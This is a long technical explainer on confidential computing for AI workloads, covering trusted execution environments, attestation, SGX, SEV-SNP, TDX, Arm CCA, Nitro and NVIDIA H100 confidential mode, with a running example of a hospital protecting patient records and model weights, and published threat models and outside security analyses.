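# Confidential computing and trusted execution environments for AI workloads

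## What confidential computing protects, and whom it must trust

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that hide a running program and its data from whoever operates the computer. Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and data crossing a network, but a processor normally works on plaintext (unencrypted data), so the data is readable in memory for as long as a computation lasts. In a rented data centre, somebody else owns that memory, and the software that manages the machine can read it.

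This hardly matters for a service that only stores files, because customers can encrypt the files first and keep the key. But a cloud service needs readable data to search it or train an AI model on it, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. An AI service also holds two valuable things in memory, the user's prompts and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model and run it elsewhere.

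### The working parts

The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the operator and other software. The operator is whoever controls the machine, whether a cloud company, its staff or an intruder with their powers. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that maintains the common definitions, lists three properties of a TEE: outsiders cannot view the data inside, change that data, or change the code. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the usual cycle. The processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key that belongs to that one workload, computes on it, and encrypts the result before writing it back, so the plaintext exists only inside the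 processor. A TEE that holds a single process is called an enclave, and one that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, so a bug anywhere in it can defeat that protection. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the host, which is the operator's own software: the firmware that starts the machine, the operating system, and the hypervisor, which creates and schedules virtual machines. Confidential computing aims to shrink the TCB to the processor, its firmware and the customer's program. But ANSSI warns that cloud companies often put their own code in the part meant for the customer's program, such as the firmware that boots the virtual machine, and that customers frequently cannot inspect it.

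The chain of checks starts from the root of trust, which is a key and some code built into the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the version in NVIDIA's processors. A key fused into the silicon establishes the GPU's identity, and at start-up the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Each layer then checks the next. Nothing checks the root itself, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer.

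A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings that go into a TEE, a short string that comes out completely different if a single bit of the input changes. Systems that start in stages can chain their hashes together. The security blog Unmitigated Risk gives the rule that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older security chip, applies at each stage of start-up:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement of the next stage)

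The bars mean that the two inputs are concatenated, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. A hash can distinguish programs, but it doesn't show whether a program is safe.

Remote attestation delivers the measurement to a remote party. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the processor model and the firmware version. A verifier, the program or service that checks such reports, traces the signature to the manufacturer's public key and compares the contents with the values it expects. Nobody should send the TEE a secret until these checks pass. A customer who skips them has only the operator's assurance that a TEE exists, so the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not apply the term "confidential computing" to a CVM that nobody attests. It also notes that measurements mostly describe the program at launch,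 so attestation will not reveal a break-in an hour later.

### A hospital, a model and a rented data centre

A hospital might want to summarise patient records with a proprietary language model running on GPUs in a rented data centre. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the hospital and the data-centre company, while the hospital, as data owner, wants to hide the records from the model owner and the data-centre company. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* says the technology can protect both the weights and the records at once.

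The operator has fewer secrets at stake, but it wants to prevent a customer's virtual machine from taking control of the server or accessing other virtual machines on it. AMD (2020) guarantees that under SEV-SNP, its CVM technology, the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine or terminate a guest. The operator also benefits because its employees cannot leak records they are unable to read.

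The chip vendor is the fourth party. It does not need to handle the records or the weights, but the other three parties depend on its signing keys and engineering, and it keeps some details of its technology secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's system works from fragmentary disclosures, and the only open-source component was the kernel driver module.

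Hardware alone cannot keep the records from the model owner, because the program that runs the model has to handle both the records and the weights. If the model owner wrote that program, one line that logs prompts would expose the records even if every chip worked as designed. The hospital can use attestation to verify exactly which program is running, but someone it trusts still has to review that program. Remote logins create a similar risk, because an administrator can use them to change a CVM after it has been measured. The strictest of the Confidential Computing Consortium's three levels of adoption removes remote logins and restricts logging.

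### What the attacker controls, and what vendors exclude

The standard threat model assumes that the attacker already controls most of the machine. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from the American research organisation, gives the attacker full control of the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the disks. AMD treats the host's firmware, device drivers, plug-in devices and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly colluding. AMD's earlier versions assumed a less hostile environment, in which the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable".

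The host also supplies much of a CVM's input. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao point out that the host loads the guest's firmware and kernel, and can later give the guest a false time or tamper with the randomness it uses to generate keys. They see value in not having to rely on host software because it is large and gives attackers many openings, not because they presume cloud companies are dishonest.

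The vendors promise secrecy and integrity against this attacker, but not availability, because a host can always switch off a virtual machine or deny it processor time.

Confidential computing also does not promise to protect against many side channels. A side channel is a trace that a computation leaves in timing, power use or memory access, from which an observer can infer the data. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that works through a secret number bit by bit, doubling for each 0 and doubling and adding for each 1. Someone who records the processor's power draw can work out the whole number, and someone who can only time the routine still learns the ratio of zeros to ones. The programmer can close this leak with a dummy addition for every 0. AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent leaks of this kind, so AMD leaves them to programmers.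 Unmitigated Risk reports that in 2026 researchers used side channels against AI workloads, reconstructing users' prompts word for word from CVMs on Intel processors by watching memory access, without breaking any encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* notice classes the techniques as known and out of scope.

A TEE does not fix bugs in the program it protects, so a flaw that lets a crafted input take over the hospital's software is still there when the software runs inside a TEE.

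Physical attacks are where the published threat models part company.

| Threat | Confidential Computing Consortium | AMD | Nertney and Mandakolathur | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host denies service | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Device on the memory bus of a running machine | In scope | Out of scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Invasive attack on the chip itself | Out of scope | Not listed | Out of scope | Out of scope |

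Physical attacks on memory matter most. NVIDIA's stated goal is to prevent a device on the memory bus from reading data or code, but its system relies on the processor vendor to protect the server's main memory. AMD, one of those vendors, has declined to promise that protection. After researchers carried out such an attack in 2025, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not release a fix. MITRE makes the cloud company responsible for physical security, which is a problem if the cloud company is the party under suspicion. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

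The protection that remains depends on the attacker. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make attacks by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that states may weigh the costs and benefits differently. ANSSI recommends CVMs as an extra layer against other tenants and flaws in the host, but finds them not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. Customers worried about such an attack should find a provider they trust or use their own hardware. The hospital can therefore worry less about a curious technician or a compromised hypervisor, but confidential computing is a poor reason to hire a data-centre company the hospital believes to be dishonest.

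The threat model of confidential computing does not cover copying a model through its answers. A customer can send a very large number of queries and train a rival model on the replies, copying some of the original's abilities without accessing its memory, changing any measurement or leaking a key. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the answers must leave the TEE to be useful and the customer is entitled to receive them. Usage limits, contracts and query monitoring can hinder this kind of copying.

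### From the locked PC to the rented server

Most of these ideas came from the personal computer, where they met a hostile reception. Around 2000, Intel, Microsoft and others formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 and standardised the TPM, a chip that stores keys and records what software a machine has started. Microsoft planned an operating-system project called Palladium that would use similar hardware. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), an analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists four features: memory that even the operating system cannot read, a protected path from keyboard to screen, storage that only the right program on the right machine can unlock, and remote attestation. A cloud customer today would recognise all of these except the keyboard path.

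Critics of trusted computing objected to its purpose. Anderson (2003), in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, traced the original motive to digital rights management, the technical locks that stop people copying films and music. Disney's server would require proof that a PC was running an approved player, then send a film that only this player could decrypt. Stallman, in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, objected that media and computer companies were planning to make people's computers obey the companies instead of their owners.

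Schoen made a more careful case in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*. He granted that the hardware brought real security and didn't stop anyone from running any program. But he objected that attestation did not distinguish software that protects the owner from software that protects the computer against its owner. A website could use attestation to reject any browser its operator disliked, and users could no longer get around this by having their browser pose as another. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let owners make their machines issue an inaccurate attestation whenever they chose. He reported that the companies resisted the idea.

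Intel brought enclaves to ordinary processors with SGX in 2015. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed it for the desktop market, for uses such as Ultra HD Blu-ray playback, where it had to protect against the PC's owner. That market proved too small, and Intel dropped SGX from consumer chips in 2021. By then, cloud companies had found another use for enclaves, AMD had begun encrypting whole virtual machines, and Google, Microsoft, Intel and others had founded the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which offered it in early access from July 2023 and in general release from February 2024.

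The old objection applies to a home PC, where the user owns the machine and a distant party, such as a film studio, demands attestation. When a customer rents a server, the cloud company owns the machine and the customer is the one demanding attestation, so a machine that keeps secrets from its owner protects the person whose data is on it. Schoen's override would defeat this protection, because an operator who could issue false attestations could pass off an ordinary server as a protected one.

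The objection still partly applies. NVIDIA also promotes confidential computing for models that run on a customer's premises, where it prevents the customer from reading the weights. A hospital that buys such a system owns a machine it cannot fully inspect, much as PC owners in 2003 would have. But the hospital agrees to this in a contract, and the aim is to protect one product rather than control every program on the machine.

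### The cryptographic alternatives

Two families of cryptography address the same gap without relying on a chip to keep the operator out. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate directly on encrypted data. The hospital would send encrypted records and get back an encrypted summary, and only the hospital could decrypt either. A device on the server's memory bus would capture only ciphertext. In secure multi-party computation, several parties split their inputs into shares and exchange messages to compute a joint result, and none of them learns another's input unless too many of them collude. Both methods slow computation, and Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates homomorphic encryption low for both computing speed and the size of data it can handle, while it rates TEEs high-to-medium for speed and medium for data size, though these are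 rough ratings with no measurements behind them. Typical homomorphic schemes also don't prove to the hospital that the server ran the right calculation, which attestation can do. Designers can combine the methods for stronger protection, but this generally slows computation further.

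## Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and the software that runs in them

Intel SGX creates enclaves, which leave the operating system outside the trusted execution environment. AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA create confidential virtual machines, which include the operating system. An enclave therefore has a much smaller trusted computing base, but a confidential virtual machine can run ordinary software almost unchanged.

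### How SGX builds an enclave

An SGX processor reserves part of the computer's memory for enclaves and divides it into 4 KB pages. The untrusted operating system still decides which page goes to which enclave, but the processor checks each assignment against its own table. According to Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained*, the table records which enclave owns each page, the address where the page belongs, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. If the operating system tries to give one page to two enclaves, the instruction that assigns the page fails.

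Setting up an enclave takes four steps:

1. ECREATE turns a free page into the control record of a new enclave, which no software can read.
2. EADD copies in the code and starting data page by page, and EEXTEND adds them to the measurement.
3. EINIT completes the measurement and closes the enclave to further loading.
4. EENTER starts the code at an entry point that its author fixed in advance.

Privileged software, such as the operating system, runs ECREATE, EADD and EINIT, while the application runs EENTER. The host can therefore see everything initially loaded into the enclave, so the enclave can receive secrets only after attestation. In the original version of SGX, EINIT also needed a token from an enclave that Intel controlled. Costan and Devadas objected that this let Intel decide whose software could use the protection.

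Enclave code has no more privileges than an ordinary application, so the operating system can still defend itself against a malicious enclave. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the registers inside the enclave and overwrites them with fixed values before the operating system takes over. The operating system keeps the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. It cannot use them to exchange two enclave pages, because the processor checks every translation against its own table. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, the processor's table can only tighten the permissions in the ordinary page tables.

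### Why large models fit enclaves badly

SGX works best when a developer can separate a small, sensitive part of a program from the rest. Costan and Devadas use the example of a medical imaging service. The enclave decrypts and analyses the images and encrypts the results, while the code that receives and stores the files runs outside it. A language model is harder to split, because prompts and weights pass through most of the inference program.

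Early chips also had very little protected memory. *SCONE*, by Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, reports between 64 and 128 MB on Intel's Skylake processors. Even the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has about seven billion weights, which fill about 14 GB at two bytes each, over a hundred times as much. The operating system can move enclave pages to ordinary memory and back, but the processor must encrypt each page on the way out, and doing so interrupts every thread in the enclave. A model that reads all its weights for each token it produces would spend most of its time moving pages.

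Another obstacle was system calls, a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as read a file or send a packet. They cannot run inside an enclave because the kernel is outside it, so the thread has to copy its data out, leave the enclave, wait for the kernel and then re-enter. In a benchmark by Arnautov and colleagues, this made file writes about ten times slower. The code in the enclave also has to treat every reply from the kernel as possibly false.

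Later server chips have far more enclave memory. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights on SGX and TDX. But SGX still required a compatibility layer, and system calls that the layer only partly supported could slow the program considerably. The researchers found TDX much easier to use for complex workloads.

### How SEV-SNP keeps track of memory

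A CVM has its own kernel inside the boundary, so most system calls never leave it. The hypervisor is outside the boundary but still allocates the memory. The guest's page tables translate a program's addresses into addresses the guest treats as physical, and a second set of tables, normally controlled by the hypervisor, translates those into actual physical addresses.

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's pages, but the hypervisor can still choose which encrypted page the guest receives. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, lists four ways to abuse this power. The hypervisor can substitute another page, restore an old copy, map two guest addresses to the same page, or overwrite a page with junk. Restoring an old copy could, for instance, bring back a password the customer had revoked.

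AMD's earlier versions had no defence against these. SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, or about 4 GB per terabyte of memory. Each entry records which guest owns the page, the guest address where it belongs and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever a guest uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page. It does not check the hypervisor's reads, because these return only ciphertext.

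The hypervisor first assigns a page to a guest address, which always marks the page as not yet accepted. To complete the assignment, the guest must accept the page with an instruction that the hypervisor cannot run on its behalf.

Suppose a guest has stored a patient record at address A, in physical page X. The hypervisor assigns page Y to the same address and redirects its page tables there. The entry for Y has the right owner and address, but the guest has never accepted Y, so the next access raises an exception. Because the guest has already accepted a page for A, it should treat the exception as evidence that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and shut down. If it accepted Y instead, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at will, so the protection depends partly on the guest kernel never accepting the same address twice.

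The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates the encryption keys, measures the guest's starting image and signs attestation reports.

### How TDX takes over the page tables

Intel moved control of the guest's private memory from the hypervisor to the TDX Module, which the hypervisor must go through to manage that memory. Intel signs the module, which runs on the main processor in a special mode, from memory that the host cannot access. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of page tables for each guest. The module maintains the secure set, which covers private memory. The hypervisor maintains the other set, which covers only the memory that the guest shares, for example to exchange network traffic. The module also records the owner of every physical page it manages, so the hypervisor cannot assign the same page to two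 guests.

To build a guest, the hypervisor requests a control record and an encryption key from the module, then supplies virtual processors and memory pages. The module adds the contents of the pages to the measurement. The guest can run only after a final call closes the measurement.

Keeping these rules in software makes them easier to update, but that software is also part of the TCB, and it has grown. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a review by Google with Intel's help, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) counted 34,862 more lines of code in version 1.5 than in version 1.0. The additions let a guest contain smaller virtual machines and let operators move a running guest to another server. During a move, a helper CVM on each server checks the other server against a policy and exchanges the key that protects the guest in transit, so the helpers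 are also part of the TCB. The reviewers found a flaw that let a hypervisor take over a guest completely. Intel has since fixed it.

### Arm CCA and AWS Nitro

Arm CCA divides a machine into "worlds" and puts CVMs in one called the Realm world. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a table records which world owns each memory page, and only the Monitor, Arm's most privileged firmware, can change it. The hypervisor can request memory for a CVM but cannot alter the table.

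AWS Nitro Enclaves are virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented Amazon server. An enclave has no disk, network connection or remote login, only a local channel to the server it came from. This protects secrets well from the customer's own administrators and from a break-in on that server. But Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation and Amazon signs the attestation, so the customer still has to trust Amazon. With SEV-SNP and TDX, a customer can instead rely on a chip company to keep the cloud company out.

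### What the host still controls

The host decides when each TEE runs and can observe the timing. It also controls the disks and network cards, so the guest must encrypt any data it sends through them. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX users must set up disk encryption themselves.

A guest sometimes needs the hypervisor to perform an operation, such as accessing a device. An ordinary hypervisor reads the guest's registers to identify the request. Under SEV-SNP and TDX, the request first raises an exception inside the guest, and the guest's kernel selects which values to share with the hypervisor. The kernel also has to check the hypervisor's reply. For instance, SEV-SNP gives the kernel a measured list of processor features so that it can detect when the hypervisor misreports them.

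Interrupts are a subtler risk because an unexpected one can make the guest's kernel misbehave. SEV-SNP has optional modes in which the hypervisor can only signal that an event has occurred, and on current chips the guest can list the interrupts it will accept. These protections don't stop the hypervisor from delaying interrupts.

| Design | Software inside | What enforces isolation | Changes to the program | What the host still controls |
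|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | One program and its libraries | Intel's processor | Split it or add a compatibility layer | Scheduling, interrupts, devices, page tables (with checks) |
| SEV-SNP | Whole operating system | AMD's processor and its firmware | Usually none, but the kernel needs support | Scheduling, interrupt timing, devices, page tables (with checks) |
| TDX | Whole operating system | Intel's processor and the TDX Module | Usually none, but the kernel needs support | Scheduling, interrupt timing, devices, shared memory |
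| Arm CCA | Whole operating system | The processor and Arm's Monitor firmware | Usually none, but the kernel needs support | Scheduling, devices |
| Nitro Enclaves | Small virtual machine | Amazon's hypervisor and hardware | Repackage it and use the local channel | Amazon's hypervisor is itself part of the TCB |

### Running ordinary programs in an enclave

A library operating system lets developers run a program in an enclave without rewriting it. It runs alongside the program in the enclave and handles the program's system calls, passing as few as possible to the real kernel. The drawback is that it adds code to the trusted computing base (TCB). Haven, an early system for Windows programs, needed only 22 kinds of call to the host but brought millions of lines of code into the enclave. When Arnautov and colleagues tried a similar design with Linux, the TCB grew fivefold on average and throughput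 halved.

SCONE passes system calls on to the host but encrypts the file and network data first. Threads outside the enclave carry out the calls, so the threads inside don't have to leave. Relying on the host for system calls keeps the trusted computing base (TCB) small, but it gives the host more kinds of call through which to attack the program.

Gramine puts more of Linux inside the enclave. *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine*, by its developers Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, says Gramine implements about 170 of Linux's roughly 360 system calls and needs fewer than 50 kinds of call to the platform underneath. Gramine leaves out some Linux features because they would enlarge the TCB too much or cannot be made secure. Each program needs a signed manifest, a file that lists the program's settings and the hashes of the files it may trust. A tool can generate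 the manifest from an existing Docker image, a standard package that holds a program and its libraries.

Gramine can also replace Linux inside a CVM, so a CVM need not contain a full operating system. Its developers report that an experimental version for TDX has a TCB about a tenth the size of the TCB of a CVM that runs Linux.

### Containers and the cloud's own layer

Most cloud companies and their customers run software in containers, such as Docker containers, and use Kubernetes to start and supervise them across many machines. The open-source Confidential Containers project fits CVMs into this system by running each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together, in its own CVM.

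But Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can still use a routine command, `kubectl exec`, to open a session inside a CVM with full privileges. The hardware does not stop this, because the request reaches the guest through its own management software. Confidential Containers can block the command with a policy inside the guest, but somebody has to write that policy and include it in what the customer checks.

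The cloud company may also supply code that runs beneath the customer's operating system. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels, and a small program at the highest level can accept memory pages and keep a virtual TPM's keys inaccessible to the kernel. When the cloud company supplies this layer, it is usually called a paravisor. It lets customers run operating systems that don't support SEV-SNP, but it also puts the cloud company's code back in the TCB, with access to all the guest's memory.

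### From container image to running server

EnclaveX, a system proposed by Schambach and colleagues, is an example of how these layers fit together. It combines TDX with an NVIDIA H200 GPU and SCONE. Several of its developers work for Scontain, which makes SCONE. The hospital from the earlier example could use EnclaveX to run the proprietary model in the rented data centre.

The model owner packages the inference server as a container image and encrypts the weights. The hospital and the model owner agree on a policy that lists the software that may receive the decryption key. They check EnclaveX's attestation service, which runs in its own TEE, and deposit the policy there.

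The data-centre company's hypervisor then creates the CVM. The hardware measures the guest's firmware, and the firmware measures the kernel, including an EnclaveX module. The module has the GPU attested and sends the reports for both the CVM and the GPU to the service. If the reports match the policy, the service issues a signing key and marks that CVM as attested, so that a second copy cannot pass as the same machine. The module then hashes the inference program and signs the hash. The service releases the decryption key to the program only after checking this hash. The program can then load the weights and accept patient records.

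An administrator who opens a session in the CVM therefore does not receive the key, and EnclaveX also disables the kernel functions that could dump the program's memory. But the key and the records are in the same guest, so a kernel flaw could expose both. Some earlier systems used AMD's privilege levels to protect a program from the guest's kernel. EnclaveX relies on the kernel instead, so the design can work with Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

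By the time the first record arrives, the hospital is trusting all of the following:

| Part | Usual supplier |
|---|---|
| Processor, microcode, TDX Module and its loaders, and the SGX enclave that signs attestation reports | Intel |
| GPU, its firmware and its driver | NVIDIA |
| Guest firmware and any paravisor | Cloud company or customer |
| Guest kernel and system software | Linux distributor |
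| EnclaveX module and SCONE | Scontain |
| Attestation service and its policy | Scontain's software, with a policy from the hospital and model owner |
| Inference server and its libraries | Model owner and open-source developers |

The hospital can inspect only part of this code. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must trust that the signed version matches it. Swidowski and colleagues could not review MCHECK, Intel's code for checking the platform's configuration, because even Google had no access to its source.

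## How one GPU joins the protected environment

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the CPU and main memory, but large models run on GPUs, which have their own cores and memory. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU on the market to extend this protection to that hardware.

### Why a protected processor is not enough

A CVM can safely store data on an untrusted disk because the guest encrypts the data first, and the disk doesn't need to decrypt it. A GPU, however, must compute on the weights and the prompt, so it needs both as plaintext in its own memory.

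An ordinary server exposes model weights both on their way to the GPU and after they arrive. They travel over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its plug-in devices, where an attacker can read or alter the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that reconstructed AI models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. Once the weights are on the GPU, the host can read them because it can address the GPU's memory and control registers directly.

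Two research designs tackled the problem before NVIDIA did. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which receives work, but had to test the changes by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. HIX (2019) changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or on GPU memory. Other researchers tried to avoid new hardware. Honeycomb, for example, analysed each GPU program before loading it.

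NVIDIA could change the chip itself, and its engineers started from a feature for copy-protected films, a region of GPU memory whose contents only the display hardware could send out. GPU confidential mode therefore has roots in digital rights management, much as SGX does.

### The engines that run confidential mode

In confidential mode, a GPU accepts work only over encrypted channels from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and blocks access by the host. On the H100, this mode requires a CPU that supports a CVM technology such as SEV-SNP or TDX. Several small engines on the GPU, separate from the cores that run the model, perform most of the security functions.

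| Engine | Role in confidential mode | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | Verifies signatures |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees keys with the driver | Encrypts and decrypts |
| SEC2 | Sets up protected memory, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands, wipes memory | Decrypts and verifies, but cannot encrypt |
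| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the GPU | Encrypt and decrypt |

NVIDIA's accounts of this division differ. In a 2023 talk, its engineers said the FSP switches on confidential mode and handles attestation, but in its patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues conclude that the difference does not affect security, because the customer has to trust both engines anyway.

### From power-on to shared keys

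The threat model lets the host install altered firmware on the GPU, so each engine starts only after something else has checked its code:

1. Code built into the FSP checks the FSP's firmware. Some boards also have a separate security chip that checks it.
2. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the CVM, puts the GSP's firmware in unprotected system memory and sends the FSP its address.
3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature on it and starts it.
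4. That first part loads and checks the rest, then starts the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, in steps that outsiders cannot observe.

The host can tamper with the firmware while it sits in unprotected memory, but the altered firmware would fail the signature check. A valid signature only proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, which could still be an old version with a known flaw. The customer has to use attestation to detect an outdated version.

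The driver and the GSP then agree on keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's white paper on the design, describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, the GSP picks *b* and sends gᵇ, and both can then calculate gᵃᵇ, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. A host that records both messages cannot feasibly calculate gᵃᵇ. However, the host could still impersonate each side to the other, so the driver also has to check that it is dealing with a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

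The two sides derive 44 session keys from this shared secret. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. The other 32 are for the H100's eight copy engines, which use separate keys for each direction of data transfer and for kernel and user software.

The GPU also sets aside most of its memory, around 90% in one example, as the Compute Protected Region. A firewall stops the host from reaching this region over PCIe. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the region, any attempt by that unit to use memory outside it raises a fault. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't write the weights directly to memory the host can read. Data has to leave through an engine that encrypts it first.

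Confidential mode also blocks other ways of getting at the GPU's data by disabling the hardware debugging port and performance counters and limiting the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on, so customers need to check which mode a GPU is in before they send it anything secret.

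### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

In the hospital example, the inference program has now decrypted the model inside the CVM and has to load it onto the GPU. One block of weights travels like this:

1. The block starts in the CVM's private memory. The processor encrypts this memory with the CVM's own key and does not let the GPU read it.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA software, which lets programs use the GPU, encrypts the block again with a copy engine's session key. It puts the result in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the CVM shares with the host.
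3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. The host and anyone watching the link can see it, but they don't have the key.
4. The copy engine checks the block, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into the Compute Protected Region.
5. The GPU's cores read the weights from there and never have to decrypt them again.

The model's output returns by the same route in reverse, under a different key.

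The encryption scheme, AES-GCM, produces a ciphertext and a tag that exposes tampering:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(key, IV, block)

The initialisation vector, or IV, is a 96-bit number that changes with every message, so two identical blocks produce different ciphertexts. Each end keeps its own count of messages. If the host records message 7 and resends it when message 12 is due, the copy engine uses the IV for message 12, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. The transfer also fails if the host changes a single bit. Using the same key and IV for two different messages would weaken the encryption, so NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the IVs run out.

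This account of the route relies partly on NVIDIA's own statements. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and saw that the calls used the copy engines' keys. But they could not trace the transfer through NVIDIA's closed software, and they label their description of the transfer as speculation.

### Plaintext in the GPU's memory

The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model is loaded. On the processor side, both access rules and encryption protect a CVM's memory. The GPU relies on access rules alone, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, a 2025 preprint by Gu and colleagues.

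NVIDIA's case for leaving the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted is that the memory shares a sealed package with the GPU's cores, so there is no memory socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. The threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the package to probe the memory or its internal wiring. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

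That argument rests on cost, so its strength depends on the attacker. A thief with one stolen card gets few attempts, but a large cloud company owns thousands of GPUs and could afford to destroy some while practising. It could then put a modified GPU into service and wait for a customer to load a valuable model. Neither NVIDIA's white paper nor Gu and colleagues estimate what this would cost.

The host can also reassign a GPU from one customer to another, which could expose the first customer's weights if they were still in memory. To prevent this, a reset clears the session keys and locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it. The lock also defeats cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine to read what the last user left in memory.

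### What outside researchers could check

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, called their preprint the first in-depth examination of the system. Most of the firmware was closed, so they had to study it indirectly. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced libraries used by the closed software with versions that logged each call, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

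The test server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. It did not yet support confidential mode across several GPUs, so each CVM in the tests had a single GPU. The tests used two versions of NVIDIA's driver, one from the 550 series and one from the 570 series.

NVIDIA's design uses a firewall to hide the GPU's control registers from the host, except for a few needed to manage the card. In the first test of this firewall, a program acting as a hostile administrator read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 reads (0.02%) did, while 99.78% returned zero.

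The firewall cuts the number of readable control register values from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This large drop is a better measure of its effect than the 99.78% of control registers that Gu and colleagues told the MLSys conference it hides, because most of those addresses returned only errors even in ordinary mode. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of the remaining 1,042 do, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

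They then examined six paths that carry data between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GSP's replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of GPU memory | Timing that hints at a transfer's size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | When a new fault arrives |
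| Unified memory | Operations on memory that CPU and GPU programs share | SEC2's queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Signed commands to erase freed memory | The commands themselves, and SEC2's completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The clearest leak was in the commands the driver sends to the GSP. NVIDIA encrypts their contents but leaves the surrounding queue in plaintext, so the host can see when the driver issues commands. The host can sometimes infer a command's type from the number of parts in the message. It could also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue positions.

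The timing leak was much coarser. Among 4,394 transfers through the GSP, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, but there was little visible difference between transfers of 8 and 256 bytes.

Unified memory, which gives programs one set of addresses for both CPU and GPU memory, needed a more elaborate design. Because the driver can no longer write commands directly into the GPU's protected memory, it first sends SEC2 a fixed set of signed commands, which create 16 work channels inside the protected region. Each channel then alternates between decrypting the next piece of work and running it. The first step is the weak point because SEC2's queue sits in shared memory without encryption or a signature. A host could redirect SEC2 to commands of its choosing, although SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature.

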